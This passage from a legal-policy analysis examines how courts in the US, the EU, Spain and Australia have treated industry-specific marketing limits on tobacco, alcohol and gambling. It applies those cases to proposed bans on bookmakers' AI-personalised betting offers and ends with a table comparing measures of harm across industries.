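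The WHO's report suggests several such rules for countries without a comprehensive ban. Governments could forbid companies to use personal data for certain kinds of advertising, even if the customer has consented. They could also ban companies from targeting vulnerable groups, or require them to steer permitted adverts away from those groups. British bookmakers already have a duty similar to the last of these. A rule that applies regardless of consent would avoid the question in the RTM case of whether an addicted customer's consent was valid.

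Because the Loi Évin listed the media where advertising was permitted, it restricted internet advertising before legislators had thought about it. A list of forbidden techniques has to be extended each time somebody invents a new one. A gambling law on the French model might allow companies to send customers account notices, safety messages and promotions that anyone can see on their website, and forbid other direct marketing. But useful new messages would also be illegal until legislators added them to the list, and the French experience suggests that industries lobby hard to lengthen such lists.

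Targeting rules don't limit the number of adverts, which generative AI could greatly increase. Rossi estimates in *Ad Overload* that British gambling brands posted about a million adverts a year on Twitter alone when staff had to design each one, and he expects AI to multiply that number. Regulators who judge adverts one at a time would fall further behind, even if every advert complied with the code. He therefore wants limits on the volume of gambling adverts as well as their content. A cap on direct messages, such as one promotion per customer per week from each company, would be simple to write and check.

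## How industry-specific marketing limits fared in United States courts

An American company can challenge even a simple marketing limit under the First Amendment, which forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Until the 1970s the company would probably have lost, because courts gave ordinary advertising no constitutional protection. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down a Virginia rule that stopped pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. Since then *commercial speech*, meaning advertising and similar expression, has had some protection, though less than political speech.

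### The four-step test

In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric utilities to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It kept the ban after the shortage ended. The justices struck it down in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), and judges still use the test they set out there:

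1. The advert must concern a lawful activity and not be misleading. Otherwise it has no protection.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting it.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must be no more extensive than necessary.

New York had a good reason to save energy, and the justices thought that adverts obviously raised demand. But they found the ban too broad because it also covered adverts for efficient devices such as heat pumps, which might have saved energy. In 1989 the Court relaxed its test for breadth a little, so a rule now needs only a reasonable fit with its aim, even if a slightly milder rule might have worked.

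### Whether harmful industries get less protection

The test does not refer to how harmful the advertiser's industry is, but for about ten years the Court seemed likely to make an exception for "vice".

Puerto Rico legalised casinos in 1948 to attract tourists, but forbade them to advertise to its own residents. The regulator read the ban so broadly that it objected to the word "casino" on matchbooks, napkins and pencils. It repeatedly fined the company running the casino at the Condado Holiday Inn, and threatened not to renew its franchise. A local court then narrowed the ban to adverts aimed at residents.

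In *Posadas de Puerto Rico Associates v. Tourism Company* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a narrowed ban on advertising casinos to Puerto Rico's residents. Justice William Rehnquist accepted the legislators' belief that adverts increase gambling, and said the casino would hardly have fought the case so far if it disagreed. The casino objected that horse racing, cockfighting and the lottery could all advertise to residents, but Rehnquist answered that legislators could reasonably see casinos as riskier than these traditional games. He added that because Puerto Rico could have banned casino gambling altogether, it could also take the milder step of restricting adverts.

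That last argument would let a state restrict bookmakers' marketing in almost any way, since the state can ban bookmakers. The Court has since repudiated Rehnquist's approach, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia notes, in cases about alcohol and gambling.

A federal law of 1935 stopped brewers from printing the alcohol content on beer labels. The government said this prevented "strength wars", in which brewers compete to sell the strongest beer, and it asked for more latitude because alcohol is harmful. In *Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co.* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the brewer. The Court accepted that preventing strength wars was a substantial interest, but found that the label ban could not achieve it because brewers could state a beer's strength in adverts in most of the country and could call a strong beer "malt liquor" on the label. Makers of wine and spirits could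 also print the alcohol content on their labels.

*44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island* followed a year later. The state banned adverts that gave alcohol prices, except inside shops. It fined a discount store $400 for a newspaper advert that gave no prices for spirits but printed "WOW" beside pictures of vodka and rum. Rhode Island argued that price adverts would start a price war and lead people to drink more. Again all nine justices voted to strike down the rule, though for differing reasons. The state had no good evidence that its ban reduced drinking by much, and it could have raised taxes, set minimum prices or run education campaigns without restricting speech.

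Four justices, led by John Paul Stevens, rejected the argument from *Posadas* outright. They thought that banning speech can be more intrusive than banning the activity, so the power to ban an activity does not include the power to ban speech about it. They also refused to create a vice exception, because legislators could apply the "vice" label to almost any product that poses some threat to health or morals, even playing cards. This objection applies equally to an industry tier based only on legislators' disapproval of the industry.

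*Greater New Orleans Broadcasting Association v. United States* (1999) is the closest of these cases to gambling rules today. A federal law from 1934 stopped radio and television stations from carrying casino adverts. Stations in New Orleans wanted to advertise private casinos that were legal in Louisiana and Mississippi. The Supreme Court accepted that the government had a substantial interest in reducing the social costs of gambling. But Congress had exempted Native American tribal casinos, state lotteries and some other gambling, so a station could advertise a tribal casino but not a private one in the same state. The Court ruled for the stations without dissent, calling the rules "pierced by exemptions and inconsistencies". It also mentioned ways to limit gambling without limiting speech, such as caps on bets and controls on gambling with credit.

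In *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court considered several Massachusetts rules, including a ban on outdoor tobacco adverts within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. The Court held that a federal law on cigarette labels overrode this ban for cigarettes, so it applied the four-step test only to cigars and smokeless tobacco. It accepted the evidence that advertising leads children to use these products, but found the ban too broad because it would have covered roughly 90% of the area of the state's biggest cities. Another rule required adverts in shops to be at least five feet above the floor. The justices thought this pointless, since some children are taller than five feet and the others can look up. They upheld the rules that made shops keep tobacco behind the counter, because these regulated how people bought the product and were unrelated to any message.

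So a legislature may treat gambling more strictly than groceries, but it must present evidence and apply the rule consistently. Massachusetts had good evidence of harm but lost because its rule was not narrow enough.

### Cigarette adverts on television and billboards

The 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette adverts seems hard to reconcile with these rulings. The tobacco companies had offered to leave television, so a group of radio station owners sued instead. A panel of three federal judges in Washington upheld the ban two to one in *Capital Broadcasting Co. v. Mitchell*. The majority thought adverts had weaker protection than other speech and that Congress had special power over the airwaves. Broadcasters could still say what they liked about smoking and had lost only the revenue from the adverts. The Supreme Court affirmed the result in 1972 without an opinion.

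The timing helped the ban survive, because the stations lost their case before advertising had general First Amendment protection. IMGL Magazine (2023) doubts that the ban would pass the *Central Hudson* test today, but nobody has much reason to challenge it, since cigarette companies rarely want the adverts back. The case is also weak support for limiting a bookmaker's texts and app notifications, because these do not use a broadcasting licence.

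In the 1998 settlement, forty-six states dropped their claims to recover the cost of treating smokers from the largest cigarette companies. In return, the companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards, adverts on buses and trains, cartoon characters and branded merchandise. Because a company can agree to give up its right to advertise, the states never had to prove that the limits met the four-step test. The settlement removed cigarette adverts from billboards throughout those states, a broader limit than the Massachusetts regulation of cigar adverts that the Supreme Court struck down in *Lorillard*.

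A state that sued a bookmaker over its bonuses could ask for similar terms, including a ban on system A. But the tobacco companies settled because they feared losing far more in court, and gambling companies have not yet faced lawsuits on that scale. A settlement also binds only the companies that sign it.

### Graphic warnings on cigarettes

Judges are usually more lenient when a government requires a company to say something. They normally uphold a compulsory notice if it is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. The long fight over pictures on cigarette packets shows that courts can still strike down such a rule.

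A 2009 law told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require pictures of smoking's effects alongside nine written warnings. The agency issued a rule in 2011 to reduce smoking, but a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down the next year because the agency had not shown that the pictures would reduce smoking. In 2020 the agency tried again with the more modest aim of improving public understanding of the risks. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, rejected the tobacco companies' free speech challenge and found the new warnings factual and uncontroversial, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal.

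The warnings are still not on packets because the companies also challenged the rule on other grounds. The new rule required eleven warnings, most of which the agency had written itself. A Texas judge postponed the rule because the agency had probably exceeded its powers, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement on 18 August in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). The judges compared the law to a menu that offers a choice of one of nine side dishes, from which no ordinary diner would order a tenth. In 2025, a judge in Georgia had cancelled the whole rule because the agency withheld important data from the public during the consultation. The government's appeal against that ruling is pending in another appeals court.

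New York's Gaming Commission should be fairly safe in requiring companies to send at-risk customers information about betting limits, provided the information is factual and the commission stays within its legal powers. The FDA's experience suggests that a regulator should claim only what it can prove. It is much easier to defend a claim that customers will know why they got an offer than a claim that fewer people will become addicted.

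### Sorrell v. IMS Health

The closest precedent for a ban on system A is *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case about companies that used records about individuals to decide whom to approach and what to offer them.

Drug companies send sales representatives to persuade doctors to prescribe particular drugs. Pharmacies have to record who wrote each prescription, and many sold these records to data-mining firms, which analysed each doctor's prescribing habits and leased the resulting reports to drug companies. With these reports, representatives could choose the most promising doctors and adapt the pitch to each one. Companies mostly did this for expensive brand-name drugs, since visits to promote cheap ones were not profitable.

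In 2007 Vermont's legislators decided that drug companies' sales visits to doctors raised the cost of health care and led doctors to adopt new drugs too quickly. Their law said that, unless the doctor consented, pharmacies could not sell records of the doctor's prescriptions or let anyone use them for marketing, and drug companies could not market with them either. Researchers, insurers and law enforcement could still use the records. The state also funded a programme to tell doctors about cheaper drugs. Legislators wrote into the law that the goals of marketing were "often in conflict with the goals of the state", which later weakened the state's defence of the law in court.

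Three data-mining firms and an association of drug companies sued over Vermont's law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc* (2011), one federal appeals court had upheld similar laws in Maine and New Hampshire as limits on conduct before another struck down Vermont's. The first court compared prescription data to beef jerky, a commodity that a state may regulate like any other.

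The Supreme Court ruled against Vermont six to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the law singled out one kind of speech, marketing, and one group of speakers, drug companies, so judges had to examine it with special care. Vermont argued that it was only regulating a commodity. Kennedy replied that a law that stopped trade magazines from buying ink would also burden speech. He thought Vermont would lose under either the ordinary test for commercial speech or a stricter one, so he did not choose between them.

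Vermont's reasons did not persuade the majority:

- *Privacy.* The law let pharmacies share the records with almost anyone except marketers, so it did little to keep them confidential.
- *Pressure on doctors.* A doctor who disliked the visits could refuse them.
- *Health and cost.* Vermont pursued these aims indirectly, by making the sales pitch less effective. The pitch worked because doctors found it persuasive, and a state may not silence truthful speech for that reason. Some doctors found the targeted visits useful.

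Kennedy said Vermont might have had a stronger position if it had allowed the sale of the records only in narrow circumstances. He also repeated an earlier remark that a state may regulate price adverts in one industry and not in others if it thinks the risk of fraud is greater there.

Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, called the law ordinary economic regulation that stopped nobody from saying anything to a doctor and only took away data that would have improved the sales pitch. He thought it would have passed the *Central Hudson* test anyway. *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a commentary by the chief counsel of the Washington Legal Foundation, which had backed the data firms in court, called the decision's meaning for later cases far from clear. That is still a fair description, and most lower courts continue to use the *Central Hudson* test when a state restricts adverts.

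### Is a personalised bonus speech?

Suppose the betting company in the worked example operated in an American state that banned personalised gambling offers, whatever technology produced them. The company sent its £5 offer to 50 customers who had lost heavily, then sued to challenge the ban.

A state that limits gambling bonuses should first argue that a bonus is money. Providence, Rhode Island, banned shops from redeeming tobacco coupons and from selling packs at a multi-buy discount. In 2013 a federal appeals court upheld the ordinance as a rule about prices. Because the discounts were illegal, an offer of one proposed an illegal sale, which the First Amendment does not protect. By the same logic, a state could ban free bets and then ban adverts for them.

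The company has a good reply. Providence banned the discounts for everyone, whereas this state would let the company give £5 to all 1,000 customers. The offer becomes illegal only when the company uses data to choose who hears about it, and Vermont lost in court for restricting that kind of targeting.

The state could avoid the problem with a price rule that requires any bonus a company gives one customer to be open to every customer on the same terms. The company could still tell anyone it liked about the bonus. Federal law has restricted some price differences between business customers since 1936, and courts treat those limits as regulation of trade. This version would be much safer in court, but a company could set terms that only heavy losers would accept.

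### The four steps applied to system A

If the judges decide that the ban restricts speech, they will go through the *Central Hudson* steps.

**Lawful and not misleading.** Brooklyn Law School's *From Marlboros to Moneylines* notes that betting adverts qualify for protection wherever betting is legal. The company wins this step for most customers, because the bonus is real and the terms are open. The state could argue that the offer misleads people by hiding why they received it, but few adverts explain that. The state has a better argument about people who have excluded themselves from gambling. If the company may not take their bets, an offer to them proposes an illegal transaction and is not protected.

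**A substantial interest.** The state wins easily. Even the justices who struck down the casino advertising law accepted that gambling has social costs.

To meet the direct-advance requirement, the state has to show that the harm is real and that the ban would meaningfully reduce it. Its best outside evidence is the Australian experiment on opting out of direct marketing, though the company would point out that the researchers dropped some people and did not test personalised offers separately. The company's own records may hurt it more. System A picks customers by the extra money each offer should bring in, so the company would struggle to argue in court that the offers have no effect. The state would still have to connect extra betting to harm, which is harder.

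The company has its best chance on the requirement of a **reasonable fit**. Most of the 50 heavy losers probably do not have a gambling problem, and the ban would deprive them of a truthful offer. The state could instead cap bets, let customers block offers, or make the company exclude anyone flagged by system C, its harm detector. The state can reply that C and the blocks would both miss many of the people at risk, and that the company may still advertise the same bonus to everybody.

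Conrad (2024), writing in a Harvard law journal, wants broader limits on betting adverts than most states have, but concludes that a complete ban on them in the media would probably violate the First Amendment. A ban on personalised offers is far narrower, and its chances of surviving a court challenge seem about even.

### How Sorrell changes the odds

The company would argue that its case is the same as the drug companies' because the state lets it use betting records to set odds, detect fraud and identify people with gambling problems, but not for marketing. The rule would therefore single out one purpose and, if it covers only gambling, one group of speakers.

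The state can distinguish its gambling ban from Vermont's law on three grounds. Kennedy stressed that doctors are "sophisticated and experienced" consumers, a description that does not fit compulsive gamblers. Vermont had also taken sides in a debate about which drugs are best and spent public money supporting its side, whereas a free bet takes no position in any debate. The exceptions in Vermont's law defeated its aim of protecting privacy, but an exception for harm detection would serve the gambling ban's aim of protecting gamblers.

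These differences are real, and the point about exceptions seems the strongest. But the state cannot repeat Vermont's mistake of objecting to marketing because it works. It has to show that bonuses work on people whose judgement is impaired. The best evidence would come from the company's tests, comparing customers with signs of gambling problems who got an offer with similar customers who did not.

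A ban on AI-made offers alone would be harder to defend. The company could still send the same offer using a spreadsheet, an inconsistency much like the one that got the casino advertising law struck down. Kennedy's comparison with ink also fits closely, because the state would be denying one industry a tool that others use to reach customers. The proposals in New York and Illinois both have this problem. New York's regulator also runs the state lottery, so a bookmaker would ask whether the lottery may personalise its own promotions.

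Narrower rules look safer. In 1995 the Court upheld, by five votes to four, a Florida rule that barred lawyers from soliciting accident victims and their families by mail for 30 days after the accident. A ban on bonuses in the 24 hours after a heavy loss would be similar because it would also protect people at a bad moment and then expire. In 1970 the Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail, and Kennedy cited that decision with approval in *Sorrell*. So a rule that lets each customer block bonuses should be safe, as long as the state does not design the choices to favour messages it likes.

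### A ban on system B

A state that banned system B's bets during a match would be regulating a product, as Massachusetts did when it required stores to keep tobacco behind the counter. Nobody has a constitutional right to sell a particular kind of bet, so the state would need only a rational reason. It could also apply the ban only to bookmakers without having to prove much about relative harm.

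The company's best argument is that some versions of the rule regulate more than the product. New York's drafts would stop companies from using AI to suggest bets to customers. A message that recommends a bet is an advert even if the bet is legal, so judges would probably treat that part like a ban on advertising. They might first ask how the software works, as the court that considered California's feed law did. A legislator mainly worried about fast betting would do better to ban the bet or limit its speed than to regulate the recommendation.

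### Limits written into a licence

Every legal bookmaker needs a licence, so a state might make a ban on A a condition of that licence. Its best argument is that gambling is a privilege the state need not grant, and that a company that dislikes the terms can go into another business.

This is the *Posadas* argument, which is no longer reliable. In *44 Liquormart*, Stevens and the three justices who joined him wrote that licensing liquor shops did not change the analysis, because a state may not make a licence depend on giving up a constitutional right. On that reasoning, a bookmaker could accept the licence and challenge the condition.

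The *SAFE Bet Act* would add another layer of conditions by requiring states to adopt its standards to escape its national ban. In *Safely Symbolic*, Ifrah Law, which represents gambling companies, expects opponents to challenge the bill under both the First Amendment and *Murphy*, the 2018 ruling on sports betting. The *Murphy* objection looks weaker because the bill offers states a choice. The free-speech objection would remain, because Congress cannot authorise states to violate the First Amendment.

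A licence condition may last for years without a court challenge. The Puerto Rico casino paid fines twice before it sued, because it feared losing its franchise. A bookmaker that depends on a regulator's goodwill has the same reason not to sue.

A state that sells betting itself is in a stronger position to limit marketing. New Hampshire's lottery, for example, offers online sports betting through an exclusive contract with DraftKings. A business that hires a marketing agent can normally tell the agent how to sell its product, and a state lottery could likewise use its next contract to rule out personalised bonuses, without mentioning AI or proving anything about addiction.

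## How industry-specific marketing limits fared in European and international courts

European companies usually challenge marketing limits as barriers to trade. EU law gives a bookmaker in Malta the right to offer its services in Belgium, and a Dutch brewer the right to sell its beer there. A Belgian limit on marketing restricts both rights, so Belgium has to justify it if a company sues.

### Proportionality and the limits of EU power

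The government must first name a legitimate aim, such as protecting health or consumers. Protecting its own tax revenue does not count. The restriction must then be *proportionate*, meaning that it suits the aim and goes no further than necessary. If Belgium banned all gambling texts to stop children from betting, a bookmaker could argue that sending texts only to adults with verified accounts would protect children just as well. But each country decides how much protection it wants, so pointing to a neighbouring country's looser rules would not help the bookmaker.

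When the EU itself makes the law, a company or a government can also argue that the EU had no power to do so. The EU has only the powers that member states gave it in its treaties. These let it harmonise laws so that goods and services can move freely between countries, but not replace national health laws with common rules. Opponents of an EU marketing ban can therefore argue that the ban is really a health measure.

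### Tobacco

Germany challenged the 1998 EU directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising and sponsorship. It pointed out that posters and cinema adverts stay in one country and that fewer than 5% of magazines crossed a border. The European Court of Justice agreed and annulled the directive in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000).

The judges accepted that the EU could ban tobacco adverts in magazines, because countries with strict laws might otherwise start to block foreign magazines. But a ban on adverts on parasols and ashtrays did nothing to help trade in those products. The directive also let countries set stricter rules and did not guarantee that a product which complied with it could move freely around the EU. The judges could not remove the unlawful parts without rewriting the directive, so they annulled all of it.

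Germany sued again over the narrower 2003 directive and lost, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Court dismisses the action brought by Germany* (2006). The judges found that differences between national laws were already obstructing trade, and that it did not matter if health had influenced the legislators' choices. Germany objected that the ban covered even local newspapers, but the judges replied that exempting local and regional papers would have made the ban's scope unclear.

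Philip Morris challenged a third directive, which required large picture warnings on cigarette packets and banned menthol cigarettes, but the judges upheld it in 2016. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris Brands SARL et al. v. Secretary of State for Health*, they found the packaging rules proportionate and said that the WHO's tobacco convention could have a "decisive influence" on how courts interpret EU law. The directive also forbids some claims on packets even if they are true, such as that one brand is less harmful than another. The judges accepted that this limits free expression, but thought that health mattered more. No similar treaty exists for gambling or alcohol, so governments that restrict their marketing lack that support.

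### Alcohol

In 1997 the Swedish food magazine *Gourmet* printed three pages of adverts for wine and whisky in its subscribers' edition. Swedish law banned such adverts in magazines for the general public, and the consumer ombudsman took the publisher to court, although nine in ten of the 9,300 subscribers worked in the trade.

The Swedish court asked the European Court of Justice for guidance. In *Gourmet International Products* (2001), the European court held that the advertising ban hurt imported drinks more than Swedish ones, because shoppers already know the local brands. Sweden could still justify the ban on health grounds, but Swedish judges would have to decide whether a milder rule would work as well. The European Commission doubted that the ban was very effective, since drinks companies could still get their products into articles and advertise online.

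Djurberg, the magazine's lawyer, reports in *A Revolution in the "Cuisine Suédoise"* that a Stockholm court found Sweden's ban on press adverts for alcohol disproportionate in 2002 and that the Market Court upheld that ruling the next year. Sweden then allowed press adverts for drinks of up to 15% alcohol.

France did better with the Loi Évin. Its ban on television adverts for alcohol covered hoardings visible during foreign football matches if the broadcast was aimed mainly at a French audience. Several foreign clubs therefore refused to rent hoardings to the rum maker Bacardi, according to IRIS Merlin's *Opinion of First Advocate General in Cases C-262/02 and C-429/02*. Bacardi sued over this in France, and the Commission took France to the Court of Justice.

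The European Court of Justice upheld France's limits on televised alcohol advertising in *Commission v France* (2004) and ruled against Bacardi the same day. The Commission and the British government had argued that the French rules were inconsistent because they covered only television, only drinks above 1.2% alcohol, and not tobacco. The court answered that member states may decide how much to protect health and how to do it. It also saw no milder alternative, because masking the hoardings on screen was too expensive and a broadcaster could not add a health warning to a logo that appeared for a few seconds.

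The two countries probably got different results partly because France had closed one medium to alcohol advertising and left the press, posters and most radio open, whereas Sweden had blocked nearly all alcohol advertising to the public. It also mattered that Swedish judges examined the facts in their own country, while the Court of Justice judged the French rules itself and left France a lot of discretion.

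### The consistency requirement in gambling

Piergiorgio Gambelli and 137 other people ran centres in Italy that sent customers' bets over the internet to an English bookmaker. Italy prosecuted them because only companies with an Italian licence could take bets. Italy could not easily claim that it wanted to protect its people from gambling, because the Italian court hearing the case noted that the state was greatly expanding betting to raise money.

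The Court of Justice ruled on the case in 2003, holding that restrictions on gambling must limit betting "in a consistent and systematic manner". Under this *consistency requirement*, a state that encourages people to gamble to raise public revenue cannot justify its restrictions by the need to reduce gambling.

*Gambelli* left it unclear how similar a state's rules for different games had to be. *The Regulation of Gambling at European Level*, a 2007 academic article, called the case law's requirements "currently unclear". The judges clarified them in 2010 in *Markus Stoß*, a group of German cases about shops that took bets for foreign bookmakers. German states had reserved sports betting and lotteries for public monopolies, which they said would prevent addiction.

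The judges accepted that games differ in their stakes, their speed and their effect on players. A state may therefore run sports betting as a monopoly while licensing private casinos (the text is on BAILII). But the German courts had found that the monopoly was advertising its lotteries heavily, and that the authorities were letting casino games and slot machines expand even though these were more addictive than sports betting. A German court could conclude from those findings that the betting monopoly no longer served its purpose. Germany has since licensed private bookmakers.

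The same judgment limits how a state may advertise its own games. Its adverts may steer people away from illegal operators, but they may not make gambling look good by saying that the profits pay for public causes, or tempt people with glowing descriptions of jackpots, though many lotteries' adverts do both.

The judges did not require a government to have commissioned a study before passing a restriction, as long as it could later give the court enough evidence that the restriction was proportionate.

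### Spain's decree on gambling adverts

In November 2020 the Spanish government issued a decree that banned welcome bonuses for new gambling customers, stopped celebrities from appearing in gambling adverts and restricted such adverts online. The online gambling companies' association sued. The Tribunal Supremo, Spain's highest ordinary court, annulled all three measures in whole or part in *Sentencia 527/2024, de 2 de abril de 2024* (2024). It left other parts of the decree in force, including the rule that confines most television and radio adverts for gambling to between 1 and 5 a.m.

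The judges objected mainly that ministers had imposed Spain's limits on gambling adverts without enough authority from parliament. The Spanish constitution protects the freedom to run a business and requires legislators to set limits on it by statute. The gambling law in force in 2020 did not authorise a ban on promotions to new customers. The judges also thought this ban disproportionate because it covered every such promotion instead of focusing on especially addictive offers or vulnerable people. They held that the government could not restrict gambling adverts across a whole medium just because children might use it.

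The American graphic warnings for cigarettes had a similar problem when judges found that the FDA had gone beyond its statute. A regulator that wants to restrict system A, the bonus picker, should therefore first check that legislators have given it the power to do so.

The decree would not have stopped A. It allowed companies to send promotions to customers who had held a verified account for at least 30 days, a group that probably includes most of the heavy losers in the worked example. The annulled rules mainly protected people who had not yet started to bet with the company.

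Welcome bonuses then returned. The Ministerio de Derechos Sociales, Consumo y Agenda 2030 blamed them for a rise in the number of online gamblers and proposed banning the bonuses in a planned law on customer service (*Consumo advierte del repunte del juego online*, 2025). The timing is only weak evidence that the bonuses caused the rise, since online gambling was growing in many countries. In May 2026 the ministry also began a public consultation on a new gambling law, which may regulate the use of celebrities and influencers in adverts (Ministerio de Derechos Sociales, Consumo y Agenda 2030, 2026). A statute would remove the court's main objection. A ban on all welcome bonuses might still face the proportionality argument, so the government would do well to collect better evidence on who takes them up and what happens to those people.

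### Plain packaging in Australia

Since December 2012 Australia has required cigarettes to come in drab brown packets, with the brand name in a standard typeface and no logo. Tobacco companies and several tobacco-producing countries challenged the law in different courts, and all of them lost.

In Australia's High Court, tobacco companies argued that the plain packaging law took their trademarks without fair compensation, which the constitution forbids. The judges rejected this argument six to one in 2012. The law left the companies few ways to use their logos, but the government gained no property from it, so the ruling did not depend on whether plain packaging reduces smoking.

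That question did matter at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where Cuba, Honduras, Indonesia and the Dominican Republic argued that the law restricted trade more than necessary. They proposed several alternatives, including higher taxes and a minimum buying age of 21. Both sides hired economists, who disagreed about the law's effect on smoking. An analysis for the Australian government found that smoking among people aged 14 and over fell from 19.4% in roughly the three years before the change to 17.2% in the three years after. It attributed 0.55 percentage points, about a quarter of that fall, to the new packets. But Australia had enlarged its health warnings at the same time, so the estimate covers both changes.

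In 2018 a WTO panel ruled for Australia in the dispute over its plain tobacco packaging. It relied on the evidence as a whole, including experiments in which people found plain packets less appealing and noticed the warnings more. The complaining countries failed to show, as they had to, that their alternatives would do as much for health. A higher tax might also reduce smoking, but Australia could use it alongside plain packaging. The WTO's appeal judges upheld the result in 2020.

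A bookmaker that says the state should let customers block bonuses instead of banning them would face the same reply, because a ban would protect some people whom the option to block would not. But the state would have less evidence than Australia had, because there are dozens of studies of cigarette packets and only one good experiment on opting out of betting messages.

The WTO has also applied something like the consistency requirement. Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws shut out its online betting companies. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the United States could restrict remote gambling to protect public morals, but a federal law on horse racing seemed to let American companies take remote bets. The judges therefore found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike.

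### Can a member state add an AI rule for gambling alone?

American judges have often struck down limits on truthful adverts because the government could not prove that the limits worked or had ignored milder options. European judges usually let governments choose how much protection they want, and have even upheld a ban on true statements on cigarette packets. But both the American ban on broadcast casino adverts and the German gambling monopoly failed in court largely because of exemptions.

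The AI Act adds an obstacle that the tobacco and alcohol cases did not involve. According to its preamble, the Act stops member states from restricting "the development, marketing and use of AI systems, unless explicitly authorised". It authorises some stricter national laws, such as those that protect workers or limit facial recognition by the police, but not stricter laws on gambling. A Belgian ban on bookmakers using AI to personalise offers could therefore conflict with the Act.

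The EU's Court of Justice annulled the first tobacco advertising directive partly because it did not guarantee free movement for products that complied with it. The AI Act rests mainly on the same power to harmonise the market, so legislators had good reason to promise that companies could use lawful AI throughout the EU. The law scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the draft Act might therefore block national rules even for the many AI systems on which it imposed almost no duties.

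Belgium could reasonably reply that a preamble helps judges interpret a law but does not bind anyone by itself. The Act also contains no rules specific to gambling, and in *Markus Stoß* the judges stressed that the EU has not harmonised gambling law. According to the case note *Philip Morris Brands SARL and Others v Secretary of State for Health*, the Philip Morris ruling also let countries add packaging rules on points that the tobacco directive had not harmonised. However, that directive expressly allowed extra rules on standardised packaging, and the AI Act has no equivalent clause for marketing. The bookmaker would add that Article 5 already lists the cases in which AI may not manipulate or exploit people, and that Belgium was rewriting that list.

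The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on this yet. The bookmaker seems to have the stronger case against a ban on AI-made offers. Its case would probably be much weaker if Belgium banned all personalised offers, regardless of the technology used, because that rule would regulate gambling marketing rather than AI as such.

Rules for System C, the harm detector, need similar care. If Belgium required bookmakers to use an AI model with a certain accuracy, it would be setting a technical standard for AI, which the Act seems to govern. It could instead require each bookmaker to identify a minimum share of its customers in trouble and let the company choose the method.

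The treaties also let a country ask the Commission for permission to depart from harmonised rules, but this would hardly help. A new national rule requires new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and gambling harm falls under neither.

Belgium would face two other legal obstacles. A country must normally send the Commission a draft of any rule aimed at online services and wait three months before adopting it, and courts can refuse to enforce the rule if the country skipped this step. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices also generally prevents countries from banning more practices than it does. But its preamble makes an exception for national licensing rules on gambling, so Belgium would be safer making its ban a condition of the bookmaker's licence.

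### Would strict rules for gambling but not alcohol be consistent?

European courts would probably accept marketing limits that differ by industry. In the Loi Évin case, the judges dismissed a complaint that France had treated alcohol differently from tobacco, and a bookmaker's complaint that brewers were treated more leniently would be much the same. The EU's own media law also varies by industry. According to Chochon, Munch and Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Stricter and more detailed national rules for audiovisual commercial communications*, it bans tobacco adverts and sets strict conditions for alcohol adverts. It has no comparable conditions for gambling adverts, which it leaves largely to member states.

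In the gambling cases, courts compared one kind of gambling with another, so Belgium's legal risk seems to come from exemptions within the gambling industry.

| National rule | AI Act problem? | Consistency problem? |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-made offers from any gambling company | Probably | Possibly, since similar offers made without AI stay legal |
| No personalised offers from any gambling company | Unlikely | Unlikely |
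| The same, but lotteries may personalise offers | Unlikely | Yes, if the state uses them to increase gambling |
| The same, but casinos and slot machines are exempt | Unlikely | Probably, since these are at least as addictive |
| No personalised offers from bookmakers, no limits on brewers | Unlikely | Very unlikely |

Governments are most likely to want the lottery exemption. Belgium could defend lighter rules for a weekly draw, because a draw is slower than betting and creates fewer problem gamblers. But if the national lottery used its own version of system A to send free tickets to its heaviest players, Belgium would have much more trouble convincing a court that private bookmakers must not do the same because personalised offers are dangerous.

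## Whether an industry's harm can be measured and the industry's boundary held

European courts would probably let legislators treat bookmakers more strictly than brewers, and American courts might too. Legislators would still have to decide which industries are harmful enough to deserve stricter AI rules, and which companies belong to those industries.

### Five ways to measure harm

The simplest measure of harm is deaths. *Burden of disease attributable to tobacco, high alcohol use, and drug use* (Zheng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that tobacco killed 7.25 million people in 2021 and heavy drinking killed 1.81 million. Its figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates the death and illness each risk causes. The WHO puts alcohol deaths at about 2.6 million, partly because it compares drinkers with people who never drink, while the Global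 Burden study counts only drinking above the level with the lowest health risk.

Another measure is years of healthy life lost. It adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness, weighted by severity. Tobacco causes four times as many deaths as alcohol but only 2.7 times as many lost years of healthy life, because drinking kills many people young and disables many others.

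Neither measure captures much about addiction. For that, a legislator could use the share of users who are dependent, or the share of revenue that comes from them. A legislator could also measure harm to people who don't use the product, such as those who breathe secondhand smoke.

| Measure | Tobacco | Alcohol | Gambling | Ultra-processed food | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year, worldwide | 7.25 million | 1.81 million | No estimate | No agreed estimate | No estimate |
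| Years of healthy life lost, worldwide | 195 million | 72 million | No estimate | No agreed estimate | No estimate |
| Share of users who are dependent | Most smokers (US) | About 8% of drinkers | 2.8% (Finland) | About 14% of adults, on a disputed test | 11% of adolescents, "problematic" use (mostly Europe) |
| Share of sales to dependent users | 90% of cigarettes (US) | 23% of revenue from the heaviest 4% of drinkers (England) | 19% of all gambling (Finland), 51% of sports betting (Connecticut) | Unknown | Unknown |
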